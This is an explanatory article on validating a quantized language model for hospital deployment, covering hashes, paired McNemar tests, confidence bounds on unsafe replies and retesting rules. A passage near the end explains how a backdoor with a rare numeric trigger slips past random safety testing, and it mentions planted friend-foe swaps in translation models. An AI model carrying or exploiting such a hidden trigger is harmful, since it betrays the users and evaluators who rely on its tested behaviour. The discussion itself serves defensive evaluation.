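The evidence file starts with a cryptographic hash of everything the server loads. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit changes the hash. The engineers hash the checkpoint, the 4-bit weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads) and the chat template (the fixed text the software puts around each message). Anyone can later check within minutes that the server holds the files the engineers tested. A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, so it is no evidence that the file is safe.

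The engineers then record how they made the 4-bit version: the quantizer's version, the full command, any calibration data, and which layers they left at 16 bits. They quantize the checkpoint again from these notes and compare the two versions' hashes. If the hashes differ, something missing from the notes, such as a random seed, affects the result, and only the copy they tested should go on the server.

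The deployed artifact includes more than the weights. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored 17.70% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.15% for the original. They suspect a bug in vLLM, the program that ran the model, because the same weights lost much less accuracy in another program. The hash of the weights would have been identical in both programs, so the hospital also records the version of its inference software, every startup option, the graphics driver and the type of graphics card.

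### Setting the limits first

The engineers write down their acceptance limits before they see any results. Otherwise they might be tempted to choose limits that the model happens to meet.

| What they measure | Limit, at 95% confidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about procedures | Falls by less than 2 percentage points | 2,000 questions, both versions |
| Harmful requests answered | Rises by less than 1 percentage point | 3,000 harmful requests, both versions |
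| Unsafe replies in ordinary use | Below 0.1% | 3,000 staff requests, 4-bit version |

The number of questions determines how strict the first limit can be. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to quantized models. The smallest change in accuracy that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

d = 2.8 × √(r / m)

where m is the number of questions and r is the share of them that exactly one version gets right. If the hospital guesses that r will be 10%, then 2,000 questions can detect a change of about 2 percentage points. Detecting a change of 1 point would take about 7,800 questions.

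Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. In their own pilot, Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their 4-bit versions on four benchmarks, using 500 questions for each comparison. The largest change was 3.2 points, but if r is 10%, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of 4 points. They could not measure r because they had not kept the individual answers. They also found that rewording the prompt changed accuracy on one benchmark by 2 to 10 points, so the hospital has to use the same prompts for both versions.

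### The paired test

The checkpoint answers 1,600 of the 2,000 questions correctly (80.0%), and the 4-bit version answers 1,596 (79.8%). Comparing the two versions question by question shows a larger difference than the 0.2-point gap in accuracy.

| | 4-bit version right | 4-bit version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint right | 1,510 | 90 | 1,600 |
| Checkpoint wrong | 86 | 314 | 400 |
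| Total | 1,596 | 404 | 2,000 |

The result changed on 176 questions, or 8.8%. As in the Clef comparison, the gains almost cancel out the losses. More answers may have changed, since the two versions may have given different answers to some of the 314 questions that both got wrong.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions where the result changed. If quantization made the model neither better nor worse overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

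(90 − 86)² / (90 + 86) = 16 / 176 ≈ 0.09

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.09 is no evidence of a change in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version that tests only for a drop in accuracy. It calculates the probability of getting at least 90 heads in 176 tosses of a fair coin, which is 41%. The exact test would have reached significance at 100 losses and 76 gains.

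But failing to find a loss doesn't rule one out. The measured drop is 0.2 points, with a standard error of √176 / 2,000, or about 0.66 points. The hospital can be 95% confident that the true drop is below 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.66, or about 1.3 points. The 4-bit version therefore meets the 2-point limit but would have failed a 1-point limit. If the engineers had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been 1.27 points and the upper limit 2.3 points, so they would have rejected the model.

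Kübler and colleagues applied the test to several variants of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 25,000 questions. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many losses if accuracy had not really changed.

| Variant | Results changed | Drop in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.31% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Original, on an older graphics card | 2.73% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
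| Original weights, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The third and fourth variants changed almost the same share of results, but only the fourth became less accurate. The engineers had produced the fourth with a startup option, without changing the weights. The first two rows suggest that harmless differences account for only a small part of the hospital's 8.8%, and the hospital can check this by running its own checkpoint twice.

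An overall pass can also hide a loss in one subject. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's questions concern drug doses, and that 14 of those answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. A fair coin would give at least 14 heads in 17 tosses only 0.6% of the time, so this would be strong evidence of a loss on dosage, even though the other 1,800 questions show a slight gain. The engineers should choose the subjects in advance. If they tested 20 subjects at the 5% level, they could expect about one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues offer a test of the worst result that corrects for its being selected as the worst.

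They also suggest dropping questions whose answers never change when the original model runs with some added randomness. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half the questions, and those left still included 86% of the answer changes caused by 4-bit quantization. That would save the hospital time when it looks for accidental losses. It would be a bad way to look for sabotage, because an attacker may well change answers that ordinary noise never changes.

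### Safety tests on the 4-bit version

The engineers repeat the whole safety evaluation on the 4-bit version, with the settings that staff will use. They can use the same paired method for harmful requests. Suppose the checkpoint answers 60 of the 3,000 harmful requests and the 4-bit version answers 66, with 21 newly answered and 15 newly refused. The increase is 0.2 points, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.5, which is within the 1 point allowed. Someone should still read the 21 new replies, because this comparison only counts them.

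To test ordinary use, the engineers draw 3,000 requests at random from a pilot with staff, and reviewers find no unsafe replies. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At 5,000 requests a day, the hospital could still see an average of up to five unsafe replies daily.

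A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of being rejected, because even one failure in 3,000 requests raises the upper limit to 0.16%. After fixing a failure, the engineers need to test the model on a new sample, because the fix may work only for the original requests.

The limit also depends on how varied the tests are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so the results tend to go together. If the 3,000 requests were really 300 templates with ten wordings each, and the correlation within a template was 0.1, they would be worth about

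3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1,580

independent tests, and the upper limit would be roughly 0.19%. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss one unsafe reply in five, the original limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

### Methods for certifying a failure rate

The calculation for 3,000 tests assumes that the engineers chose the number in advance. But people often test for a while, look at the results and decide whether to continue, so they have several chances to stop when the results happen to look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. It limits the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

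The method works like betting that this chance is below 0.1%. The gambler wins a little money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses a lot after each session with one. Testing can stop once the gambler holds 20 times the starting money, because if the chance were 0.1% or more, the bets would be fair at best and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that amount. A gambler who bet everything each time would multiply the money by 1.001 after each clean session and reach the target after about 3,000 of them, but one new kind of failure would wipe out 99.9% of the money. The method therefore spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, which means it needs more sessions.

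Failures of a known kind don't count against the limit, because the developer is supposed to have fixed or planned for them. A model that often made the same known mistake could still pass, so the hospital would need this method as well as its limit on all unsafe replies.

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a certificate for regulators. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, and a statistical tool then estimates whether the system stays within that rate. The tool makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the highest score that any wrong answer receives. It fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would win, even when that happens too rarely to observe directly. But when the changes are typing errors in text for a language model, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the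 formal guarantee doesn't hold.

To cover many inputs, the tool averages the estimates and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages. This margin shrinks slowly as inputs are added, so a margin of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million inputs, compared with 3,000 for the zero-failure test. The proposal's example is a car's emergency braking system with a permitted failure rate of one in a billion. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70,000 years to process at a million images per second.

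The certificate explicitly excludes malicious attacks, and the hospital's zero-failure result doesn't cover them either. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that opens when a message contains a particular eight-digit number. If one ordinary request in 100 million contains it, the chance that any of the 3,000 tests does is 0.003%. The hospital's conclusion would be correct, since the failure rate on ordinary requests is far below 0.1%. But the attacker would send the number every time, and the failure rate on those messages could be 100%. Kaur shows that a test with no failures on one source of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another source without some assumption that connects them.

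Safety tests can still catch planted faults that appear often, such as the friend-foe swaps in the translation models. If a fault appears only with a rare trigger, the hospital has to rely on other evidence, such as who trained the checkpoint and whether its hash matches the one the developer published.

### When to repeat the tests

The last page of the file lists the changes that would make its results out of date.

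| Change | What the engineers repeat |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, quantizer, quantizer settings or calibration data | Everything |
| New inference software, startup options, driver or graphics card | The paired tests, against the accepted 4-bit version; everything if a limit is exceeded |
| New chat template or standing instructions | Accuracy and safety tests |
| New users or a new kind of question | Safety tests, on a fresh sample of requests |
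| A hash that doesn't match | Nothing until they have explained it; the server stops |

The second row needs care because the 8-bit cache that made Llama less accurate was only a startup option. The hospital should also turn off the server's automatic updates, which could replace the tested software overnight.

### What developers and hosts publish

Some developers now avoid part of the problem by evaluating the form they release. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports every benchmark result at 4-bit precision, the precision at which the company releases the model. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card describes two open models that also finished training with 4-bit weights. These releases have no 16-bit reference version to differ from, though converting them again could still change their behavior.

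Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, mostly in a 4-bit format, and other companies soon converted it again to suit their own hardware or software. NVIDIA's model card (2026) lists the quantizer's version, the conversion method, the exact build of vLLM and a patch needed to run the model properly. It also compares the converted model with the original on six benchmarks. Three scores rose and three fell, none by more than 0.8 points. The card doesn't include margins of error, counts of changed answers or safety tests.

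AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* includes the complete quantization script, which is better than most records, but it reports only one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell from 96.82% to 96.36% after quantization. To reproduce the result, users have to edit the inference software so that it always emulates the 4-bit arithmetic, even on chips that support the format directly. An avionics engineer would ask for a second test without the emulation. The test commands also load a model with a slightly different name from the one on the page. It is probably the same model under an earlier name, and a published hash would let users check.

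A third conversion, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, accounts for all 249,694 blocks of weights and lists which ones are in 4-bit form. It reports that four benchmark scores are within two standard errors of the published originals. This criterion is easier to meet with a smaller test, because asking fewer questions makes the standard error larger.

*Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that training Google's small Gemma 3 models to tolerate 4-bit rounding reduced the damage to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 54%. That figure is useful for comparing two ways of quantizing, but a hospital couldn't tell from it which answers or refusals had changed. Red Hat AI comes closer to what the hospital needs. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 4, a model that detects harmful text, on several safety datasets and published the results next to the original's. The 4-bit version caught 76.1% of harmful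 prompts on one dataset, down from 77.6%, and 93.8% on another, up from 93.1%.

Companies that host open models introduce differences of their own. Willison (2025) called for a standard set of tests that hosts or their customers could run, and noted that OpenAI had begun to supply a compatibility test for its open models. Moonshot AI found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, many caused by wrong sampling settings. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests the company published in response. One checks that the host enforces the right settings, another uses long answers to expose quantization losses that don't show up in short ones, and a third checks whether the model calls outside tools correctly. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. None of the tests measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

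The developer's own figures can be wrong. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, averaged eight runs of its corrected version of OpenAI's open models and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported the models' tool-calling scores by 5 to 10%, possibly because of bugs in the original test setup. The hospital should therefore test the checkpoint itself rather than copy its scores from the developer's announcement.

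Safety reports on full-size models often lack the same basic numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful replies and tests. The largest of eight widely used test suites had 2,100 prompts, too few for even a perfect score to support a limit of 0.1%.

Counts of changed answers would be the easiest missing evidence to supply, since anyone who has run both versions on the same questions already has them. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports them for tool-using Polish-language models. When one model went from 8 bits to 4, it newly failed four of 67 tasks and newly passed eight. When it went from 8 bits to 2, it newly failed 21 and newly passed one. With only 67 tasks, the 4-bit comparison could easily miss a drop of several percentage points, but readers can work that out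 from the counts.
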